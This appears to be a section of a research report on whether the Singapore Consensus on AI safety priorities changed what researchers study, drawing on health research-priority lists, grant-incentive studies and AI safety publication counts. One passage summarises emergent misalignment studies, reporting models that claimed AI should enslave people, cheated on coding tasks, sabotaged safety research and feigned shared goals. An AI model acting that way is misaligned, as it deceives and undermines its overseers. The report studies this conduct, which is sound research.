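*Two decades of the CHNRI method (2006–2025)*, whose author coordinated the child mortality exercises, says the resulting papers "directed global funding for priority research". But in 2016 Rudan and colleagues still described finding a way to detect such effects as a challenge for the future. Child mortality was already the subject of a United Nations development goal, so funders had a strong reason to spend more on it even without the exercises.

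### What happened to the questions on the lists

The most detailed recent follow-up concerns childhood cancer, for which a James Lind Alliance partnership had produced 23 research priorities, including a top ten. In *Does Current United Kingdom Childhood Cancer Research Address the James Lind Alliance*, Bish, Gibson and colleagues (2026) collected details of grants that 30 British funders awarded between January 2020 and July 2025. They matched 452 studies, worth almost £113 million, to the priorities. A second researcher checked a random fifth of the studies and agreed with the first 88% of the time.

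Eighteen of the 23 priorities received some money. One of the five that received none was improving children's experience of being in hospital, through things like better food and more open visiting. It ranked sixth overall, and the children and young people who took part had ranked it first.

All 452 studies matched at least one priority, mainly because the top priority, "effective and kinder" treatments, is so broad. It covered 365 studies (81%) and £94.2 million of the funding. About 85% of those studies were pre-clinical, such as laboratory work on how tumours develop, so they may take many years to help a patient. A funder could truthfully say that all of its childhood cancer research supported the list, but researchers would surely have looked for better cancer treatments without it.

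Bish and colleagues had no comparison group, and the period they studied began when the partnership was only starting to collect questions, so some of the grants are older than the list. They can therefore show where money went, but not whether the list affected funding. The five unfunded priorities are more informative, because they received no grants from the funders covered despite being on the list.

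Funders may not have noticed these gaps. Representatives of 16 cancer research funders met to discuss the priorities after they were chosen. What they believed their organisations were funding largely matched what they thought should be funded. Bish and colleagues wondered whether each funder assumed that somebody else was paying for the rest.

They also summarise earlier follow-ups, which found similar gaps:

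- In palliative care, the charity Marie Curie found that several priorities had little or no funding. When researchers repeated the exercise in 2023, some money had gone to the top 11 priorities. But the first priority, care outside normal working hours, came only ninth for direct funding.
- In type 1 diabetes, a comparison of funded studies with patients' priorities found no funding for research on the psychological and social effects of living with the disease.
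- In chronic fatigue syndrome, there was only limited evidence that recent research reflected the partnership's priorities.

The palliative care study is the most useful of these because it has measurements from before and after the list. It still can't separate the effect of the list from other reasons funders may have become interested, because it didn't track similar questions that the partnership had left out.

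Crowe and colleagues compared 126 treatments mentioned in James Lind Alliance priorities with 1,069 in non-commercial trials registered between 2003 and 2012 (corrected figures), and concluded that the two had an important mismatch. Some of the trials must have begun before the relevant lists existed, so the mismatch is better evidence that researchers and patients want different things than that the lists failed to change research.

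### Lists that people did act on

A network of children's emergency departments in Britain and Ireland had more success. In 2015 it published its first list of research priorities, based on surveys of its members. *Refreshing the paediatric emergency medicine research priorities across the UK and Ireland* reports that studies at multiple hospitals have since addressed most of those priorities, and that the results have helped update national guidelines.

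The network reported these achievements itself, and some members may have proposed questions they already planned to study. But the people who wrote the list also ran the hospitals' joint research, so they didn't have to persuade anyone else to adopt it. The international network of AI institutes was in a similar position in 2026, when three members answered questions from a list they had helped to write.

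Funders can also encourage the use of a list by attaching money to it. Bish and colleagues welcome a standing funding call for British studies based on James Lind Alliance priorities. The call's reference to these priorities is a decision-linked citation, because applicants can use a partnership's list to show that their work is eligible. None of the calls for proposals described so far uses the Singapore Consensus this way.

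*How can we improve priority-setting for investments in health research?*, a study of tuberculosis, reports a recurring view among interviewees that priority lists have limited influence on investment partly because they are too broad. It also suggests that academics who review grant applications may act as gatekeepers. Even when a funder sets money aside for a listed topic, such as finding undiagnosed cases, reviewers can favour proposals that fill gaps in knowledge over those of most practical use to patients.

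### What it costs to move a scientist

Kyle Myers's *The Elasticity of Science*, the study of American medical research discussed earlier, estimates how much money it takes to make a scientist change topic. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) awards many grants through open competitions, in which scientists can propose almost any health research. It also issues requests for applications, which set money aside for subjects it has chosen. If changing topic had no drawbacks, scientists would crowd into whichever competition offered more until the two were equally attractive. When they ignore a generous request because it is too far from their usual work, the money they pass up gives an idea of how much it would take to make them switch.

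Myers measured that distance with software that compares the wording of a request with that of a scientist's earlier papers, giving extra weight to rare terms they share. His online appendix describes more than 20 million pairings of a scientist with a request, of which about one in 1,800 led to an application. One version of the analysis allowed for scientists' expectations about how many rivals they would face. In that version, raising similarity by one standard deviation (a common measure of how much cases vary) added about 17.5 applications per 10,000 pairs, and raising the money on offer by one standard deviation added about four.

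In the 2018 working paper, Myers estimated that moving a scientist's work by one standard deviation would take a fourfold increase in funding, or an extra $1 million a year. That implies an increase from about $330,000 to $1.3 million a year. The abstract of the 2020 version omits the estimate.

One standard deviation is a modest change of topic. Myers gives the example of a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. A closely related next project would be to test a dengue vaccine in the same species. A more typical next project would be to test a vaccine against simian immunodeficiency virus, a relative of HIV, again in rhesus monkeys. Myers estimates that the scientist would need about four times as much expected grant money to choose this project over the dengue one. Persuading the same scientist to study heart disease would presumably take far more.

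The estimate could be too high. NIH staff told Myers that they often use requests to fill gaps in their portfolio, and scientists may have left those gaps because the topics seemed unpromising. In that case, part of the extra money would compensate scientists for working on an unattractive subject rather than for changing direction. The requests may also be worth the extra money, because Myers found that they seem to attract more productive scientists.

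### Whether winning the money makes a difference

While Myers studied who applies, Mancuso and Broström (2023), in *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention*, studied what applicants did afterwards. They followed 21 targeted calls by the Swedish Foundation for Strategic Research between 2011 and 2018, and compared scientists who won grants, scientists who applied and lost, and similar scientists in the same fields who never applied. For each group, they measured how closely papers published before and after the call resembled its text.

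Applicants moved towards the topic of the call more than non-applicants did. But any difference in speed between the average winner and the average loser was too small to detect statistically. This was especially striking for junior winners, who might have been expected to be more flexible.

One explanation is that scientists who write a proposal read about the topic, find collaborators and have ideas, which they may pursue with other money if they don't get the grant. This would be encouraging for anyone who writes a research agenda, because it suggests that thinking seriously about a topic can matter more than being paid to study it. However, reading a list of priorities takes much less effort than writing a proposal, so it would probably have a smaller effect.

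The other explanation is that people applied because they were already heading towards the topic, in which case the calls may have changed very little. Mancuso and Broström matched applicants with comparable non-applicants, but matching can't account for what a scientist was already planning to do next. Comparing the Alignment Project's winners with its unsuccessful finalists would leave the same ambiguity if both groups moved into alignment.

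Even when a grant changes someone's work, the change may not last. According to Mancuso and Broström, Myers found that winners of targeted NIH grants at first published papers close to the requested topic but drifted away from it after a few years.

Scientists have good reason to be reluctant to change subjects. *The pivot penalty in research* (2025) finds that the impact of new work falls steeply the further researchers move from their previous work, and that larger moves are less likely to end in a publication. The penalty appears in nearly every area of science and in patents, and it has grown over the past five decades. It even affected researchers who turned to COVID-19, where the need for new work was obvious. A researcher who follows an agenda into an unfamiliar subject may therefore produce weaker work than one who ignores it.

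### What carries over to AI safety

The problem of broad entries applies most directly to AI safety, because most research in the field would match something in the Singapore Consensus, much as every childhood cancer study matched a priority. A follow-up study of the Consensus should therefore look for entries that attracted no research and for shifts in research between entries.

The match between the Consensus and later AI safety papers should also be closer than the match found in the health studies. Patients often want research that scientists don't find interesting, such as how to improve hospital food. AI safety researchers helped write the Consensus and had little reason to include topics that none of them wanted to study, so a close match would be weaker evidence of the list's influence than it would be for a list written by patients.

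Myers's dollar figure probably doesn't apply to AI safety, because it partly reflects the price of laboratory equipment, which can exceed $100,000 for a single piece. But AI safety researchers who change topic still have to learn a new literature and find new collaborators, and the penalty for moving applies across so many fields that AI is unlikely to be an exception.

AI safety also has many newcomers. Myers judged scientists by their earlier papers, but a student choosing a first topic has none. A list might influence such people easily, especially in a field growing this fast. The Swedish results give some reason to doubt this, but even the junior scientists in that study had already published.

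Competition for grants makes it harder for money to attract established outsiders. Myers's estimate concerns expected funding, which depends on both the size of the grant and the chance of winning it. The Alignment Project funded 60 of more than 800 applicants, with an average of about £450,000 each, so the expected funding per application was at most about £34,000. That would be a weak reason for a statistician with no interest in alignment to start working on it. Those who applied were probably already curious about the subject.

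The largest difference from health research is that much AI safety research happens inside companies. The roughly 373 people counted as working full-time on safety at four leading developers don't depend on grants for their salaries, so a call for proposals based on the Consensus would mostly not affect them. Their managers can assign them a new topic without offering four times the money, although the penalty found in patents suggests that the resulting work might be worse. For the list to change what these researchers work on, their managers would have to accept its priorities. Myers's data cover NIH applicants, so they can't show how hard it is to persuade managers.

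## What AI safety researchers published before and after

If researchers change what they work on, their papers should eventually show it. This takes time because the main machine learning conferences, ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, close submissions months before they meet. For 2025, ICLR and ICML closed submissions before the Singapore Consensus existed, and NeurIPS closed them about a week after it came out. Almost all of the 2025 papers at these conferences, including those presented in December, therefore belong to the period before the Consensus. ICLR and ICML 2026 were the first of these conferences where it could have had much effect.

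### How many papers there are

*How much of ML research is about AI safety* covers all 55,794 papers that these three conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026, except those for NeurIPS 2026. A language model classified each paper from its title and abstract into one of four classes: AI safety, reliability and explanation, ethics and fairness, or general capabilities. Safety papers made up 1.5% of the total in 2023, 4.2% in 2024, 6.1% in 2025 and 8.3% in 2026.

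The share nearly tripled in 2024, then rose by about 46% in 2025 and 37% in 2026. Its growth rate was falling before the Consensus could have affected it, and continued to fall afterwards. There was no sudden rise to attribute to the Consensus, but an effect is still possible, since growth might have slowed more without it.

*Whose Safety?* used a similar method, but in two stages, for ten conferences, including three on AI ethics. The first stage kept any paper that might be about safety or ethics. In the second, a model reread those papers' abstracts and dropped papers that treated the subject as a side issue. As a check, a different language model repeated both stages on a sample. The two models agreed on 98% of papers in the first stage but only 85% in the second, so the exact totals are uncertain.

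Other researchers have searched for keywords. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts preprints, papers posted online, often before peer review. *Brainrot* (Chalkidis and Søgaard, 2026) searches the titles and abstracts of papers at leading AI conferences.

| Dataset | What it counts | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *How much of ML research is about AI safety* | Papers at three conferences | 370 | 744 | 999, without NeurIPS |
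| *Whose Safety?* | Papers at ten conferences | 580 | 1,282 | Not included |
| *A genealogy of AI safety* | Preprints | 2,191 | 3,813 | No full-year figure |
| Chalkidis and Søgaard | Papers at leading AI conferences | No exact figure | Over 2,000 | Not included |

The totals differ partly because people define safety differently. An earlier classification by Roytburg and Miller counts most research on reliability and explanation as safety. Of 1,882 papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety, *Whose Safety?* put only 27% in its own safety class.

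The Emerging Technology Observatory, a project at Georgetown University, reports in *AI safety* that researchers at American organisations contributed to 11,829 safety articles between 2019 and 2024, or 21% of the world's total. That implies about 56,000 articles worldwide, far more than the 900 conference papers that *Whose Safety?* found for 2020 to 2024. Changes over time are therefore only meaningful within a single dataset.

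ETO also reports that Chinese output grew by 365% over those years, compared with 66% for the United States. If Chinese researchers published many more safety papers after joining the Consensus, the increase could just be the same trend continuing.

### Which topics grew

Interpretability is the largest topic in both conference datasets that used language models. In *Whose Safety?*, it makes up 35% of safety papers from 2020 to 2025, compared with 19% for red-teaming and 18% for alignment training. Chalkidis and Søgaard instead find most papers on false information and discrimination, which the other two datasets mostly classify as reliability or ethics. Safe reinforcement learning, in which systems learn by trial and error without doing damage, is a prominent topic in *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a review from before the Consensus. *Whose Safety?* puts some of that work under general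 machine learning.

*Whose Safety?* shows that research on understanding models fell from 56% of safety papers in 2020 to 33% in 2025. Research on attacking, defending, training and testing models rose from 18% to 60% over the same period. Agent foundations, the mathematical theory of idealised agents, fell from 18% to less than 1%.

However, the number of safety papers grew 38-fold over the same period. Based on the percentages, papers on understanding models rose from about 19 to about 417. Papers on agent foundations rose from six to about eight, even though the topic almost disappeared as a share of the field. The shift towards attacks and safeguards came as companies released chatbots. Since the data end in 2025, nearly all of that shift came before the Consensus.

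Preprint counts suggest that interpretability has recently grown faster than AI safety research as a whole. *A genealogy of AI safety* counts 125 interpretability preprints in 2023, 257 in 2024 and 657 in 2025. The 2025 increase was about 2.6-fold, compared with 1.7-fold for all safety preprints. The Consensus lists interpretability, but this growth is weak evidence that it had an effect, because interpretability's growth rate had risen every year since 2022 and researchers posted some of the 2025 preprints before May. The search also used fairly new terms, such as "sparse autoencoders", so the counts may partly reflect how fast those terms spread.

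System safety assessment, another listed subject, had also been gaining attention. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviews 112 studies relevant to safety cases and finds that their number rose sharply from 2024.

Tests for dangerous capabilities are the most interesting topic for judging the Consensus, because the 2025 edition named some of this testing as an area of mutual interest. *Whose Safety?* found 11 papers on such tests at ten conferences up to 2025. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* found 55 at only three conferences, but it includes 2026. The higher count could reflect a large increase in 2026, or only that the two studies classified papers with different instructions and different versions of the language model. The second study's dataset is public and gives the year of each paper, so counting its papers by year would help show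 whether there was an increase.

### Who cites the Consensus

Citation indexes can show how many papers cite the 2025 Consensus, but the total would include papers that mention it in passing as well as those that cite it as a reason for choosing their topic. Nobody seems to have published a breakdown. An evaluator could make one by downloading the list of citing papers on a given date, drawing a random sample and sorting the citations into three groups: background, definitions or methods, and reasons for choosing a topic.

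*Whose Safety?*, from November 2026, belongs in the second group. It cites the 2025 edition as one source for its definition of AI safety and for the 19 topics into which it sorts safety papers. The Consensus therefore helped determine how the paper measured the field, but it was not the reason for the research. The paper asks why AI safety researchers pay so little attention to harms to Black people, a question it draws from the philosopher Sylvia Wynter, and it treats the Consensus as an example of the narrow definition it criticises.

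Some of the 19 topics also came from Anthropic's recommended research directions, which had been a source for the Consensus. A similar list could probably have been built for the paper without the Consensus.

Other documents that might have cited the Singapore Consensus do not, including two discussed in earlier sections, Baek and colleagues' report on data leaks and the Schmidt Sciences research agenda. *A genealogy of AI safety* draws on a table of 323 events in the field's history. Its account of 2024 to 2026 leaves out the Consensus, though it includes summits, laws, the International AI Safety Report and a July 2025 paper in which researchers from rival companies and the British institute asked developers to keep models' written reasoning open to monitoring. These examples are too few to represent the whole literature, but none shows a researcher choosing a topic because of the Consensus.

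### How a proper test would work

A better test would compare topics that the Consensus stressed with similar topics that it only mentioned. The evaluator would have to choose the pairs using only data from before May 2025, so that later results could not influence the choice. Counting papers by the date researchers first posted them would avoid the long delays of conference publication.

The numbers in this example are invented:

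| Papers posted | Year to May 2024 | Year to May 2025 | Year to May 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stressed topics | 50 | 100 | 240 |
| Similar topics, only mentioned | 40 | 80 | 160 |

The stressed topics gained 140 papers in the year after the Consensus, but most of that increase would probably have happened anyway. Both groups had doubled the year before, and the comparison group doubled again. If the stressed topics had done the same, they would have reached 200 papers. The test therefore credits the Consensus with 40 papers, an increase of 20%. In the logarithms that Jin and colleagues used for scientific prizes, the gap between the groups widened by

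ln(240/160) − ln(100/80) ≈ 0.18,

and e^0.18 is about 1.20.

A 20% difference could still be chance, particularly in AI. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026) examines papers at five large conferences between 2017 and 2025 and finds that topics change abruptly rather than gradually, but it does not try to explain why. Two topics could grow together for years and then diverge because of a new model or technique. If that happened in June 2025 to a topic the Consensus stressed, the test would show the difference as an effect of the Consensus.

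An evaluator could deal with some of this by using many pairs of topics, so that one jump mattered less. Repeating the calculation with false publication dates for the Consensus, such as May 2023 or May 2024, would also help. If gaps of 20% often appeared after the false dates, a gap of that size after the real date would be weak evidence that the Consensus had an effect.

The comparison topics have to be similar to the topics the Consensus stresses, so the Consensus may draw researchers to both. Suppose it led more researchers to study tests for dangerous capabilities, and some of them went on to study how models cheat on tests. Research on both topics would grow, and the comparison would underestimate the effect of the Consensus.

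It is hard to pair topics on the list with comparable topics outside it because the list is so broad. The contents page of the *Singapore Consensus* (2025) has 13 headings under its three main areas, ranging from measurement to societal resilience. Of the 17 safety topics in *How much of ML research is about AI safety*, the Consensus clearly excludes only policy, which accounts for 26 of the 2,328 safety papers, or about 1%. Policy papers are also a poor comparison for technical ones, because policy researchers often publish elsewhere and respond to different events. *Whose Safety?* is even less useful for finding topics outside the list, since some of its categories come from the Consensus.

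That leaves comparing topics that received more emphasis with topics that received less. The areas of mutual interest could count as emphasized topics, but readers could reasonably disagree about how to classify the rest. Evaluators could get the answer they wanted by choosing which topics to pair, so they should publish their choices before counting anything.

The 2026 edition's influence may be easier to test, at least on mental health research. Casper and Mindermann, two of its lead writers, and their colleagues made mental health one of seven concerns for policymakers. Chalkidis and Søgaard found only ten papers on cognitive and mental health among about 18,000 at leading AI conferences in 2025. An increase from so few would be easy to see but harder to attribute to the edition, because suicides among chatbot users had already drawn attention to the subject. An evaluator would need to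 compare it with a similarly neglected topic that was also in the news but that the edition had not stressed.

### Research that followed a finding

The influence of an experiment published ten weeks before the Consensus is much easier to trace. In February 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported that training a model on a narrow set of bad examples can make it behave badly in general, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The trained model gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, sometimes including the claim that AI should enslave people. On a set of selected questions, it gave harmful answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did.

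Training on the same code did not have this effect when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, so the examples' apparent purpose mattered. The model seemed to have learned something about what kind of assistant it was, but nobody knew quite how.

In June 2025 Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced the same effect with bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports tips. It appeared even in a model with 0.5 billion parameters, small enough to run on an ordinary computer. The same month, researchers at OpenAI reported patterns inside a model that corresponded to a misaligned "persona", and found that a few hundred good examples could largely reverse the effect.

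In November 2025, Anthropic researchers found a similar effect in training closer to what companies do. A model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to sabotage safety research and pretend that it shared its developers' goals. *Nature* published a version of the original study in January 2026.

These later papers cite the earlier finding as their starting point, and several include its name in their titles. Someone else might eventually have discovered the effect, but these experiments would very likely not have taken the same form in 2025 without Betley and colleagues' result.

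They would also count as matches for the Consensus. The 2025 edition recommended research on how training data affects a model's behaviour, and the use of deliberately flawed models as a research tool. Someone who counted papers on those subjects before and after May 2025 would find an increase and might credit the Consensus, although much of the work grew out of a finding from February.

This is a single case, chosen because it was successful, and most papers don't prompt comparable follow-up work. It still suggests why a finding can change what researchers work on faster than a list of topics can. Betley and colleagues gave other teams an unexplained result and a method they could copy with few resources, so a follow-up could start within days. Researchers who learn from a list that a subject is important still have to find a question they can answer.

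Conference counts may miss much of the research on deliberately flawed models. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* classifies only five papers as mainly about such models, but the language model that sorted the papers may have put others under different topics. Companies also often publish these experiments as reports or preprints.

### How researchers choose their topics

Most explanations of how AI safety researchers choose topics come from observers, not from surveys or interviews. Chalkidis and Søgaard suggest five reasons why some risks get more attention than others:

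- Companies have to comply with laws, for instance on discrimination.
- They want products that customers trust and enjoy using.
- Some harms, such as violent text, are easier to recognise than others.
- Researchers prefer problems on which they can make quick progress and publish.
- Universities follow the AI industry, which has more money, computing power and staff.

None of these involves a list of priorities. But Chalkidis and Søgaard say their explanation rests largely on their own perception. They also want more research on addiction to AI and the loss of human skills, so they have a reason to describe current choices as poor.

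*I had Claude read every AI safety paper since 2020* is blunter about academic careers. Its author thinks most of the nearly 4,000 papers in their database exist to build reputations, not to make a catastrophe less likely. They built the database by starting with about 350 papers, collecting papers that cited at least three of them, and having a language model pick out those on safety. It doesn't record why anyone wrote a paper, so the claim about motives is one newcomer's impression. If that impression is right, the Consensus would influence these researchers mainly by making a topic easier to publish.

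Employers probably strongly influence what researchers at AI companies work on. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) finds that between January 2020 and March 2025 company researchers concentrated on testing models and on alignment. They published little about AI agents or about risks that appear after a product's release. The Consensus asks for work on both, so these findings are a useful baseline for measuring later changes. But companies now sell agents, which gives them a commercial reason to study how agents fail, with or without the Consensus.

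Companies also influence people they don't employ. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* lists Google DeepMind staff on 107 safety papers but credits them with leading only about 42, because they often work with or mentor outside teams. MATS, a fellowship programme that pairs people new to AI safety with experienced mentors, led the most papers, with 48. A mentor's suggestion may influence what these newcomers work on more than any list of research priorities does.

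Of the 954 safety papers from 2026 whose full text was available, only 150 (about 16%) had a link to one of the safety organisations or funders that the dataset tracks, compared with five of the nine safety papers in 2019. The method misses some links, but most of the field's recent growth has come from outside these organisations. The researchers responsible for that growth may be the largest audience for the Consensus, since they have no safety programme to guide them, but they may also be the least likely to have heard of it.

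ETO's *Still a drop in the bucket* ranks Google, Carnegie Mellon and Stanford as the biggest producers of AI safety articles, with Tsinghua fifth. All four had staff at the Singapore meeting and among the contributors to the *Singapore Consensus*, so a match between their later papers and its research priorities would be weak evidence that it influenced them.

Researchers can't study some topics because they lack access to the necessary models or data. Anyone can examine the inside of an open-weight model, and 38% of the 2,182 safety papers in *Whose Safety?* analyse models' internal workings. Chalkidis and Søgaard note that academics often lack the datasets needed to study malicious uses. Only one of the 2,182 papers is mainly about biological risk, though other research on it may have gone unpublished because it is too dangerous.

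Conferences also seem to favour some methods. *Whose Safety?* finds that 94% of safety papers rely on automated measurements, about 1% use evidence from human participants and fewer than 1% use evidence from systems in real use. The Consensus calls for several kinds of research that need such evidence, including uplift studies. Uplift studies require volunteers, ethical approval and often months of work, while a team can run an automated test on a new model in an afternoon. A researcher who agrees that uplift studies matter may still choose the automated test to finish a paper before the next deadline.

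## The objection that consensus lists include everything and direct nothing

One possible reason published research shows no visible shift is that the Singapore Consensus recommends nearly everything. Rivals who want a joint document can most easily reach agreement by including every party's favourite topics and dropping whatever any party strongly opposes. Researchers in every existing programme can then claim the experts' approval, and none of them has to stop their work.

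If this objection is right, the document becomes less useful as more parties sign it. Each new party wants to add some topics and resist some demands, so the list gets longer and the demands get weaker. If every major power and company signed, the document might no longer change anyone's plans.

Many projects so far match the Consensus, but none clearly resulted from it, which fits the objection. But researchers might equally have ignored a short, ranked list that came without money. How the organisers compiled the list and what happened to other kinds of lists can help distinguish these explanations.

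### What critics have published

Nobody seems to have published a detailed version of this objection to the Singapore Consensus. At least one person who had skimmed the 2026 priorities said in an informal online discussion that they were too broad and mostly unrelated to human extinction.

The closest published criticism is a remark in *Expert Survey*, which came out in the same month as the first edition. It counts the Consensus among several good overviews of the field, but notes that "none of these attempt to explicitly rank research directions". The worry is that without a ranking, funders and newcomers will follow the most visible laboratories and the current fashion, and neglect less publicised work that matters more.

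*Whose Safety?*, discussed in the previous section, makes almost the opposite complaint, that the Consensus defines safety too narrowly. Both criticisms could be right, because a list can include nearly everything its contributors study and still leave out problems that nobody at the meeting worked on.

### The argument from climate science

The general argument is older than AI safety. In *The Limits of Consensus* (2007), Oppenheimer, O'Neill and colleagues applied it to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments. They argued that the emphasis on consensus had "put the spotlight on expected outcomes" and could hide more extreme possibilities from policymakers. Michael Oppenheimer was a lead author of several IPCC reports, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Climate scientist questions consensus process*.

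The article's main example was sea level. In 2007 the IPCC's summary for policymakers projected a rise of 18 to 59 centimetres by 2100. That range left out the chance that the ice sheets of Greenland and West Antarctica would flow into the sea much faster, because the available models could not represent it. The upper limit was lower than in the previous report, although recent observations had given scientists new reasons to doubt the models. West Antarctica alone holds enough ice to raise the sea by about five metres. The previous summary had estimated its contribution after 2100, but the 2007 summary did not mention it, presumably because the experts could not agree. Grist's *Climate change the limits of consensus* reproduces much of the article.

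Oppenheimer and his co-authors saw a precedent in research on the ozone layer. From 1974, nearly all models of ozone loss omitted certain chemical reactions that most researchers had discounted. Assessments played down the omission until 1985, when scientists reported an ozone hole over Antarctica that the missing reactions turned out to explain.

A letter in reply, *A closer look at the IPCC report* (2008), accused the critics of "several misleading statements" about the sea-level projections. The critics had acknowledged that the summary mentioned a possible larger contribution from ice and that the full chapters described the uncertainties, but they complained that policymakers remember the number and miss the caveat. *Foundations of Scientific Consensus for International Cooperation* (Velasco, Fournier-Tombs and colleagues, 2025) still lists the softening of summaries among the drawbacks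 of the IPCC's process.

The Singapore Consensus should have faced less pressure to soften its wording than an IPCC summary, which 195 governments approve line by line. Its contributors took part as individuals and didn't need any government to approve each sentence.

Experts who cannot agree how fast the ice will melt may leave the question out of an assessment, but they can easily agree on an agenda that recommends research on it, as the contributors to the Consensus did for loss of control. An agenda does leave out disagreement about how much each topic matters, so Oppenheimer and his co-authors' argument applies more to the order of the topics than to the topics themselves.

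Their point about summaries carries over too, since the contributors' disagreement about the order appears only in the conclusion of the 2026 Consensus.

### Three ways to combine priorities

An invented example shows how much a joint list depends on the method used to compile it. A security agency, a consumer regulator and a company that releases open-weight models each rank five research topics. Each party wants its top two topics on the list and opposes its last choice. A topic earns five points for each first place, four for each second place, and so on down to one.

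| Topic | Security agency | Consumer regulator | Company | Does anyone oppose it? | Does anyone want it? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for open-weight models | 1 | 1 | 5 | Yes | Yes | 11 |
| Oversight of very capable AI | 2 | 5 | 1 | Yes | Yes | 10 |
| Incident reporting | 3 | 3 | 3 | No | No | 9 |
| Measurement methods | 4 | 4 | 2 | No | Yes | 8 |
| Content labelling | 5 | 2 | 4 | Yes | Yes | 7 |

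If the parties keep only what all of them accept, the list consists of incident reporting and measurement methods. If they keep everything that anyone wants, it has four topics and leaves out only incident reporting, which is no party's favourite. If they add up the points, safeguards for open-weight models rank first and oversight second. A funder who followed the points and could afford two topics would choose those two, neither of which is on the list of what all parties accept.

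The objection describes parties who combine the first two methods, adding every topic that any of them wants and then dropping every topic that any of them opposes. Here that leaves only measurement methods, which two of the three parties ranked fourth.

The example also shows why rivals might avoid adding up points. The company would have to sign a document that ranks its least favourite topic first. A list of everything anyone wants is easier to sign, because it includes both of each party's favourites and no party has to say that another's topic matters more.

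### Which method the Singapore process resembled

The 2025 *Singapore Consensus* came closest to keeping everything that anyone wanted. It merged existing agendas and was meant to include the topics that participants suggested. Its stated aim was also to "synthesise points of broad consensus", which implies that it left out topics without wide support, but it doesn't name any.

Opposition does not seem to have removed many topics. Staff of companies that release open-weight models contributed to the 2026 edition, yet it prioritizes the risks of these models. Both editions also include loss of control. But the published list can't confirm this, because it wouldn't show topics that someone blocked in private.

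The objection is more accurate about commitments. Neither edition names an amount to spend, a deadline or a programme to cut. The contributors seem to have accepted nearly every topic but almost nothing that would bind an employer.

While preparing the second edition, Concordia AI, the Safe AI Forum and the Singapore AI Safety Hub ran a workshop, with support from IMDA, to review the first. Their invitation, *Singapore Consensus on AI Safety Priorities*, lists three topics for discussion: which priorities remained urgent, what the next edition should emphasise and which areas had been overlooked. The organisers welcomed people who had never read the Consensus. Newcomers can notice gaps that insiders miss, but they are less likely to know which entries to cut.

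### Whether specialists can rank research

*Expert Survey*, which the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy produced with outside researchers, is the best evidence that specialists can do more than list topics. It divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas in 20 categories. Respondents chose the categories they knew and rated from one to five how far they agreed with two statements about each area. The first was that solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (importance). The second was that an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant, measurable progress (tractability). Each area's "promise" score, out of a maximum of 25, was its average importance rating multiplied by its average tractability rating.

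The organisers invited 515 researchers, many of them the writers of important papers in each area, and 53 rated at least one area. They answered between 21 December 2024 and 4 March 2025, before the meeting in Singapore, so the Consensus cannot have influenced the answers. The survey gives scores for the 76 areas that received at least three ratings on both questions. These are the top five and the bottom three:

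| Rank | Research area | Importance | Tractability | Promise | Importance ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Forecasting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3 |
| 2 | Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| 3 | Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
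| 4 | Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
| 5 | Testing hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| 74 | Explaining why very large models learn well | 2.00 | 3.33 | 6.67 | 3 |
| 75 | Finding out which solutions training methods favour | 2.67 | 2.33 | 6.22 | 3 |
| 76 | Analysing how training searches for solutions | 2.00 | 2.33 | 4.67 | 3 |

The experts preferred practical tests and monitoring to the theory of machine learning. They also distinguished between kinds of work that a broad list puts under one heading. Checking whether interpretability methods are reliable ranked 13th, while searching for the parts of a model that perform particular functions ranked 60th. A funder could use these rankings to choose between two interpretability proposals that would both match the Consensus.

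The two questions also separate a problem's importance from how cheaply it can be addressed. Controlling who can access a model and what they can do with it scored 4.75 for importance but only 2.75 for tractability, so it came 44th overall. A government with far more than $10 million to spend might reasonably put it near the top. Any ranking depends on the budget, which is a problem for a document addressed to everyone from doctoral students to ministries.

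The exact order is not very reliable. The top area received only three ratings for importance, all fives. If a fourth expert had given it a three, its average would have fallen to 4.5 and it would have tied for fourth place. A one would have dropped it into a tie for 14th.

A larger problem is that different people rated different areas. If specialists in one subject rate more generously than those in another, their subject ranks higher even if it deserves no more funding. The survey was anonymous, so the organisers could not check whether people favoured their own research. All but one of the 53 respondents considered at least one area both important and tractable, which may be partly because experts believe in their own work.

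Twenty-nine areas got too few ratings to score. They include every area under fairness, accountability, ethics and privacy, as well as tests of whether AI can automate AI research, for which the 2026 Consensus calls for better measures. A funder could easily mistake these gaps for low scores. Experts also disagreed sharply about some of the areas they rated, most of all about building AI systems whose safety people can verify mathematically. The survey covered 105 areas, and respondents suggested 16 more. Experts tend to suggest additions when asked what is missing, whether or not rival governments are taking part.

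Specialists will score topics when asked, but the survey is weaker evidence that they could agree on a ranking. The organisers calculated the ranking with a formula, and no respondent had to endorse it or say that one topic deserved money more than another.

### Whether a ranking would have cost signatures

Defenders of the Consensus can reply that ranking the topics would have driven some contributors away. No public evidence shows that anyone threatened to leave over priorities, but the 2023 statement that requested a third of research budgets fits this explanation. None of its signatories listed a post at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic. However, its organisers may not have invited company staff, and a demand for money is harder to sign than a ranking of topics.

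The health partnerships described earlier show that groups with different interests can agree on a ranking, since patients and clinicians regularly settle on a top ten questions. But a doctor whose question comes eleventh loses much less than a company might if an international document ranked the risks of its main product first.

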